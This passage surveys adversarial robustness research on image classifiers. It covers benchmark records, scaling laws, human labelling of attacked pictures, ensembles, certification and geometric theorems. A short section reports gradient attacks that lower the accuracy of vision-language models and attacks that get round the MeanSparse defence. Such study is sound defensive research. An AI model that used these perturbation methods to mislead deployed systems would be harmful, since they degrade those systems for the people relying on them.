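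The constants matter too. In the smooth case, *C*₁ equals the number of dimensions times a further constant that depends on the densities and the norm. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the 3,072 dimensions times ε is about 96, while no two pictures are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Every classifier therefore satisfies the bound unless the further constant is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, which assumes that both classes occur throughout a bounded region. The number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)<sup>3*d*/2</sup>, which is roughly 10<sup>6,900</sup> for CIFAR-10.

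The robust error can be high even when the two boundaries are close together. Suppose we remove the strong feature from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues and keep the 10,000 weak ones, with η = 0.03. The Bayes classifier then predicts the sign of their average and is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.02 towards the opposite class shrinks the class means from ±0.03 to ±0.01. The sign of the average is still the best predictor on these attacked inputs, and this is the worst possible attack of this size against that classifier. The Bayes classifier is therefore also the robust optimum, and the two boundaries coincide. But the average now lies only one standard deviation from the boundary instead of three, so the classifier is wrong on 16% of attacked inputs. No classifier can do better under attack, even though robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy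 in this problem.

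## What adversarial training has achieved on image benchmarks

Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018 labels 44% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The best network now labels about 75% correctly, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Progress is slower on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and RobustBench halves the ℓ∞ budget for it to 4/255.

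### The record on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result, 74.97%, which is not in the table. Its network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The paper reports a gain of 3.9 points over an older record of 71.07%, but the gain over the network of Bartoldson and colleagues is 1.3 points.

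*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the models in RobustBench, gives first place on ImageNet to a Swin-L transformer with a component added by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024).

| Benchmark and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
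| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024), first in RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 (2020) | 53.83% | 18.95% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023), first in RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with added component (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

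The two numbers in a name such as WideResNet-94-16 give the network's depth and width. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) put robust accuracy at about 47%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L without the added component, a rise of about 15 points, with 79.7% clean accuracy. The 2026 figures come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, which is too small to rank Swin-L with and without that component.

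The leaderboards have changed little since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the same networks in first place on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Larger networks, synthetic pictures and better recipes

More training data made the largest difference. In October 2020, one research group trained a WideResNet-70-16 network with and without extra photographs. According to RobustBench, the extra data raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Network size mattered mainly when there was enough data. WideResNet-70-16 was 3.1 points more robust than the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 when both were trained with the extra photographs, but only 0.3 points more robust than the shallower WideResNet-34-20 when neither was.

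Synthetic pictures then replaced the extra photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. Once trained on CIFAR-10, it can generate any number of new labelled examples. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic pictures reached 66.10% in 2021. In 2023, the same architecture reached 70.69% with 50 million pictures from a better generator, and the record network of 2024 used 300 million. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on synthetic pictures alone, and it reached 71.7%.

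Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. With only the original CIFAR-10 training set, their mid-sized transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, these accuracies rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The joint increase fits Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation that part of the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from a shortage of data.

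The generator adds no photographs beyond those it was trained on. It probably helps because adversarially trained networks otherwise memorise those photographs. The large gap between training and test accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests such memorisation.

Longer training also helps. The robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' larger transformer was 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, where an epoch is the equivalent of one pass through the training set.

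Changes to the training method have brought smaller gains. TRADES, a 2019 method that many later record holders adopted, reaches 53.08% under AutoAttack with the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used. A more recent experiment suggests that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training pictures that a network classified correctly but that an attacker could get misclassified with a tenth of the budget. Weakening the attacks on these pictures during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Their tests used fairly small networks, so the method may not improve the records.

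Some apparent progress has come from attacks that failed for technical reasons. MeanSparse, a component that Amini and colleagues add to a trained network, suppresses small variations in each internal feature around its average value. Adding it to the record CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the component also interferes with the gradients that the attack follows. RobustBench now lists 73.10%, from an attack that replaces the component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. MeanSparse also raised accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% on another CIFAR-10 network and from 42.67% to 44.78% on the leading CIFAR-100 network, but stronger attacks cut the two results to 68.94% and 42.25%. In all three cases, the known robust accuracy is now lower with the component than without it. The ImageNet figure of 62.12% comes from AutoAttack and could fall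 in the same way.

### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

The best clean accuracy of a robust network in the table above is 95.76%. That is higher than the clean accuracy of the undefended network in the first row, but lower than the 99.50% that the best undefended classifiers score on CIFAR-10.

Bunzel measured the difference for 186 models in four RobustBench tracks, using several baselines. Three come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. For the undefended models on each dataset, Bunzel took the best result, the median, and the median of the top ten, both for all models and for only those marked as using no extra training data. Another baseline is the best undefended result up to the year in which each robust model appeared. The last is an undefended network of the same architecture or, if no result exists for one, a related architecture.

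The table shows the mean clean accuracy of the robust models and their mean loss, in percentage points, against four of these baselines.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against best undefended | Loss against median undefended | Loss against same architecture, with proxies | Loss against same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
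| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing each robust model with the best undefended model of its time changes the first loss column by at most 0.12 points, because undefended models had nearly reached their present accuracy by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and by 2022 on ImageNet. The ten most robust models in each track do better than average but still trail the best undefended model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. No robust model beats its same-architecture baseline by more than 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 or 0.39 on ImageNet, and none beats it at all in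 the other two tracks.

The averages cover quite different kinds of model. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. A small network built for certification lost the most clean accuracy, 54.77 points. A system that combines a robust network with an undefended one lost the least, 4.27 points, and has a clean accuracy of 95.23%.

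The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches use a different architecture as a proxy. For example, Bunzel uses WideResNet-40-8's 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in place of the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet-70-16. This probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, reaches 96.00%.

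On CIFAR-100, the proxies have the opposite effect and overstate the loss in clean accuracy. Bunzel reports that the most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the same proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average loss of 17.47 points is therefore too large, and the 13.96 points from exact matches is a better estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

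The baselines also come from other projects, with their own training recipes and data. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses the original published weights instead of newer ones from an improved recipe, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller. The filter for extra data is also unreliable. The best ImageNet model listed as trained without extra data has the same 91.00% accuracy as the best model overall, CoCa, which was trained on huge collections of web images. Bunzel acknowledges the proxy matches and the imperfect filter, and recommends retraining both kinds of network under one protocol.

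Even in the exact matches, the effect of robust training cannot be separated from the effect of the amount of data and computation. Every track still shows a loss, with averages ranging from 4 to 14 points. Theorists disagree about how much of such a loss is unavoidable given the data, as the previous section explained.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of differing quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test pictures, a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

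$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the training set grows. The third, *E′*, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures from a given generator.

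Both *B′* and *E′* depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. The measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. The formula can be written as

$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{q}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{s}$$

where *q* and *s* are two further fitted constants. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, the fit gives a remaining loss of 0.56. For a perfect generator it gives 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert this into a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy.

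The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. With good synthetic data, both should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

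Reaching the ceiling would take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would require about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, about a billionth as many. At any scale, adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training.

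The law predicted the results of larger training runs well, but the ceiling is much less certain. It is an extrapolation from networks with a robust accuracy below 75% to about a billion times more computation. A different formula that fits the same runs gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. All the networks were WideResNets, and Bartoldson and colleagues say other architectures need testing. Wu and colleagues' results with transformers suggest that the architecture matters. Their mid-sized transformer uses 22 billion operations to process a picture, compared with 39 billion for WideResNet-70-16, and was slightly more robust after the same number of epochs (71.31% compared with 70.69%). Better architectures could allow progress with less computation even if the ceiling is real.

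### How people label the attacked pictures

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked picture, rated their confidence as high or low, and later labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked pictures.

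The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so the blurriness of small pictures does not explain most of their errors. If they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

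Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for instance seeing a clear image of the wrong animal. The others showed no clear object. These attacks are label-changing perturbations, even though the 8/255 budget was supposed to rule them out.

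The remaining 1,902 pictures, 72% of the network's failures, still showed their original class. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%. The combined score, which adds the people's correct answers to the network's, rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Most of the present gap therefore comes from the network's errors on valid pictures, whatever the final ceiling is.

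The agreement between the human score and the scaling law is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people worked on the project. The pictures were also the ones that defeated this network, and AutoAttack would have produced different pictures against a different network. The human score shows only how often the original class remained visible to the three people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it does not measure how people would perform against attacks designed to fool them.

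### Combining a robust and an undefended network

Since undefended networks are better on ordinary pictures and robust ones are better under attack, a system can run both and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that the two networks give to each class:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{undefended}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

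The weight α must be at least one half, or the undefended network could override the robust one no matter how confident the robust one was. The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Undefended networks can be extremely confident in a wrong answer under attack.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the undefended network always gives its chosen class a probability of 1. On an unaltered picture of a dog, the robust network wrongly gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3, while the undefended network chooses "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 0.30 and "dog" 0.58, so it classifies the picture correctly. Now suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the undefended network chooses "dog". The robust network still gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, so the mixture gives them 0.54 and 0.43 and correctly chooses "cat". In general,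 the mixture chooses the robust network's top class when the robust network gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the undefended network's choice. In this example, that threshold is 0.67.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that detects signs of an attack and adjusts α for each image. On CIFAR-100, this system reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best single network. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has no third network. It rescales the robust network's scores with a three-parameter formula that widens the gap between its more and less confident answers. On CIFAR-100, this gave 83.08% clean accuracy, 7.86 points more than the robust network alone, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.87 points. On ImageNet, it reached 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

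Neither system eliminates the remaining failures under attack. An attacker can nearly always fool the undefended network, so the mixture depends on the robust network being right by a sufficient margin. When an attack fools the robust network, the undefended one can seldom correct the answer, because the attacker can usually fool both with the same alteration. The mixture therefore classifies correctly most of the images that the robust network gets right under attack, and fails on nearly all the others. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeed on more than half the images.

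An attacker can try to fool the third network along with the two classifiers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues note that detectors like this one work against the kinds of attack in their training data but may not work against others. They trained theirs with an attack designed for the whole system, but say that covering every possible attack is infeasible.

Some of the gain in clean accuracy also comes from a better undefended network, which can learn from large datasets that adversarial training has not yet used well. This gain is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a single network can learn to be both accurate on clean images and robust without a loss in either.

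### Other attacks, and accuracy with a certificate

Training against one norm gives only partial protection against another. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to a picture. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move 12 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture through their whole range, or all 3,072 by about one level each. Training against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 exposes a network to faint changes spread over the whole picture, but never to complete changes in a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard against several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

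Training a network against several norms at once may lower its clean accuracy more than training against one. In the tests of *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), MSD, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, labels 81.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. XCiT-S12, a transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone, labels 90.1% correctly. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the extra norms may account for only part of the difference.

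Protection against visible alterations is similarly narrow. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Starting from a suitable pretrained network can help. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained architectures in 1,440 training configurations and measured their robustness to five kinds of perturbation. Convolutional networks, an older design than transformers, often did best when pretrained on large labelled datasets.

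The best certified accuracy is much lower than the best accuracy under attack. The only certified figure in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is 32.24% at 8/255, for a five-layer network from 2020 with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Melis and colleagues raised certified accuracy at that budget to 35.84% in 2026, still less than half the 74.97% that the best transformer achieves under AutoAttack. A better verifier could add less than one point to either certified figure, because the older network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and the newer network's is also within a point of its certified accuracy. Large networks are more accurate under attack, but nobody has yet found a way to certify them at this budget without losing most of that advantage.

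### Whether large-scale pretraining has removed the weakness

Ordinary training on enormous datasets has made classifiers more resistant to many visible alterations, but progress with data alone is slow. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their alterations included geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur, noise and changes of artistic style. For each model, they measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that an alteration caused it to misclassify, and fitted the average across the six types of alteration to the number of training pictures *x*:

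$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

Ten times more data thus lowers the failure rate by about 3 points. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the fitted rate falls from 36% to 23%. If the line continued, it would reach zero at roughly 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> pictures. The 3-point figure may overstate the effect of data, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points. The quality of the data also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures, although some other models had trained on about 155 times more data.

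These alterations were fixed in advance, not chosen to be the worst for each model, so a model can resist them and still fail against an attacker who uses its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applied PGD to the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two large models that answer questions about images. Both lost accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when the attacks were stronger.

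Pretraining does not replace large-scale adversarial training either. In work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. It reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% under a 20-step PGD attack. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a mid-sized transformer without pretraining, using 50 million synthetic images for 2,000 epochs. It reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under the stronger AutoAttack.

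## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

In 2018, several research groups published theorems suggesting that no amount of data or training could remove adversarial examples. The theorems hold for every possible classifier because they rest on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. That geometry is not in doubt, but whether it limits the classification of photographs depends on what each theorem assumes about the data.

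### Concentration of measure

Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image is chosen at random between 0 and 1. The possible pictures fill a 3,072-dimensional cube, and nearly all of them look like static. A classifier labels a picture "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, so each label covers half of the cube. High and low values mostly cancel out, so almost every picture has an average very close to 0.5. For 95% of the pictures, an alteration with an ℓ2 norm of 0.57 is enough to change the label, while two random pictures are typically 22.6 apart. Spread evenly over the picture, the alteration changes each value by less than three levels out of 255. If the pictures had a million values, an alteration of 0.57 would still be enough, but random pictures would be about 408 apart.

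Dividing the cube differently does not help much. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space, a fact known as concentration of measure. In the cube, whatever its dimension, at least 99% of the volume lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from any such set. The proofs use isoperimetric inequalities, which give a lower bound on how much a set grows when we add every point within a given distance of it.

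When sets that cover half of a sphere's surface are extended by the same distance in every direction, a half-sphere grows the least. On a sphere of radius 1, a half-sphere extended by 0.05 covers about 52% of the surface in three dimensions and more than 98% in 3,072 dimensions.

### From the cube to any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "dog" to at most half of the cube. At most one class can fail this condition. The other labels then fill at least half of the cube, so almost every point in the cube is within a short distance ε of a point with one of those labels. The points that keep the label "dog" under every change of norm ε or less have a total volume of at most *e*<sup>−πε²</sup>/(2πε).

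Many dog pictures could still be safe if they were crowded into that small volume. The theorem therefore depends on the peak density of the class, *U*, which is 1 if dog pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if they are crowded together anywhere. A random dog picture is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

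The published statement has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct to π from the proof.

With ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the fraction is 0.456/3.142, or 0.145. For *U* = 1, the theorem then guarantees that at least 85% of dog pictures are misclassified or open to attack. The guarantee falls to 56% for *U* = 3, and it is negative, and so uninformative, once *U* passes about 6.9. With a larger ε, the guarantee stays above zero for larger values of *U*.

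| ℓ2 budget ε | Guaranteed share when *U* = 1 | *U* at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 145 |
| 2 | over 99.9999% | 3.6 million |
| 10 | practically 100% | about 10<sup>138</sup> |

Even these values of *U* are low for pictures. If no colour value in a class fell in the top 1% of its range, the class would occupy at most 0.99<sup>3,072</sup> of the cube's volume, and *U* would be at least 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

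Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that photographs may lie on a low-dimensional surface in the cube, which would make *U* infinite. They reply that one can thicken the surface by adding a little random noise to every value and then attack the noisy pictures. But noise of up to 8 levels in either direction around a single picture still gives a peak density of about 16<sup>3,072</sup>. The theorem would then require a budget of about 52, close to the cube's full diagonal of 55. For a class that varies in a few directions, the required budget would be only slightly smaller.

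The result is also weaker for the ℓ∞ norm, which most benchmarks use. If a classifier only checks whether a single colour value exceeds 0.5, an attacker can change its answer anywhere in the cube with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but in only 6% of the cube with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A sharper version of the theorem accounts for how much of the cube each label covers. For ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, it guarantees that an attack succeeds on 94% of pictures with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but only 13% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

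The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it applies to perfect classifiers and to people. If people assigned one of ten labels to every point in the cube, small changes would alter their answers too. So some of the adversarial examples the theorem guarantees may be perturbations that change the correct label, such as slightly darkening a picture that was barely bright enough to be labeled "bright".

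### Theorems with other assumptions about the data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, allow pictures to occupy a tiny part of the cube. They assume that a generator produces the pictures from lists of *d* random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that moving the list by a distance *t* moves the picture by at most *Lt*. Concentration of measure then applies to the lists. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

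$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

Setting η = 2*L* gives 83%. If *d* = 100, *L* = 1 and the pictures have about the same norm as the lists, this η is a change of size 2 to a picture of norm 10.

The altered picture also comes from the generator, so it counts as natural under the theorem. But a smooth generator must also produce pictures partway between any two classes. If there is a gap between real pictures of dogs and real pictures of cats, such a generator does not describe them. Fawzi and colleagues similarly argue that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

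They also estimated the bound for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with *d* = 100. It implies that for a quarter of the pictures, changing the picture by at most 10% of its norm is enough to change the label. The measured figure was 0.02% for an undefended network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier about fifty times as robust as the adversarially trained network.

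Two other groups start from a classifier that makes some mistakes and ask how far away the nearest mistake is. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), the inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere an input is on. If a classifier has accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about

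$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about two in a million.

One of the networks made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The true class never changes in this attack, so these errors are mistakes by the network. They are avoidable, because a simpler network trained on 50 million examples learned a boundary with no errors. When the simpler network was trained on one million examples, it still had adversarial examples, although its estimated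 error rate was 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits do not follow the spheres' pattern. They built a set that contains 1% of MNIST pictures and lies 6.59 away from the average picture. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be much farther from typical pictures than the network's were.

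Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any data distribution that shows concentration of measure, including uniform data in a cube. They use the error-region definition, so the result doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. Suppose the data fill a cube with 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is wrong on 1% of it. An inequality that Shafahi and colleagues derive for attacks on a few pixels implies that changing about 300 of the 10,000 values is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. Finding the right 300 could in principle be infeasible, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an efficient algorithm can find the attack for some of these distributions.

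Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, count every possible picture of a given size once, without assuming anything about which ones occur. In any class that contains at most half of all possible 32-by-32 colour pictures, fewer than 2.3% of the pictures keep their label under every change to 85 of their 3,072 values. No theorem that covers all classifiers could prove a much tighter limit, because a classifier that adds up all the values and compares the total with a threshold comes within a constant factor of this one.

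Dai and Gifford also apply this to people. If a person leaves at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled because they look like static, most of the labelled ones are a few changes away from being unlabelled. They compare this to line drawings, where a few pixels carry the meaning, and conclude that a computer vision system should share people's sensitivity to such changes. But the theorem counts all labelled pictures equally, and photographs are such a tiny share of them that every photograph ever taken could be among the 2.3% that are safe.

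### Localized classes and separated classes

Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal, in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and use an ℓ2 budget ε. A class is localized if some region *S* satisfies

$$q(S) \ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

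where *q(S)* is the probability that a random member of the class lies in *S*, δ is a small error rate and *C* is a constant. Pal and colleagues use the word "concentrated", but a localized class is almost the opposite of what concentration of measure requires. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.018 after scaling, and *e*<sup>−*n*ε</sup> is about 10<sup>−24</sup>.

Their first theorem shows that localization is necessary. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class is localized, with *C* equal to the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If *K* classes are equally common, all are localized, with *K*δ in place of δ and *C* equal to the largest volume that the classifier assigns to any class. This is because a robustly classified input must lie at least ε inside its label's region, and in high dimensions very little of a region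 lies that far inside. Shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of its volume.

This condition excludes few problems. Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie at least ε from the edge of the ball, so all inputs are in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε. The smaller ball has at most *e*<sup>−*n*ε</sup> times the volume of the full ball, so every class is localized if *C* may be as large as the full ball's volume. They acknowledge that the condition is weak when *C* is large. Their example is a collection of 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always returns "dog" has a robust error of only 5%.

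Localization is also not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Two classes could lie in the same tiny region, in which case no classifier could tell them apart even without an attack. Or they could occupy separate thin layers so close together that a small change moves an input from one to the next.

The sufficient condition, which Pal and colleagues call strong concentration, adds separation. Each class *k* must have a region *S*<sub>*k*</sub> such that

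$$q_k(S_k) \ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_k\Big(\bigcup_{j\ne k} S_j^{+2\varepsilon}\Big) \le \gamma$$

where *S*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>+2ε</sup> contains every point within 2ε of *S*<sub>*j*</sub>. In words, at most a share γ of each class may lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns label *k* to every point that is within ε of *S*<sub>*k*</sub> and not within ε of any other region. This works for the same reason as the nearest-class rule that Yang and colleagues used for separated classes.

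The sufficient condition concerns how far apart the classes are, while the other condition concerns how small their volume is. Separation is also very nearly necessary. Suppose two inputs from different classes are 2ε apart or less. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so a classifier that was robust at both inputs would have to give that point two labels. If a robust classifier exists, nearly all of each class must therefore be more than 2ε from nearly all of every other. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled pictures are consistent with this separation in the ℓ∞ norm, but a sample cannot establish it for a whole distribution.

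In one of Pal and colleagues' examples of such a problem, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. The points of one class have distances from a pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The density of the first class grows without limit towards the pole, so *U* is infinite and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples. A flat boundary just outside the first class separates the two robustly, because in high dimensions almost all of the second class lies near the equator.

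### The same pictures at several resolutions

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable by enlarging MNIST digits, turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to the width of the picture, because a higher peak density cancels the effect of the extra dimensions. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, even after adversarial training, so they suspect that the complexity of the pictures matters more than their dimension.

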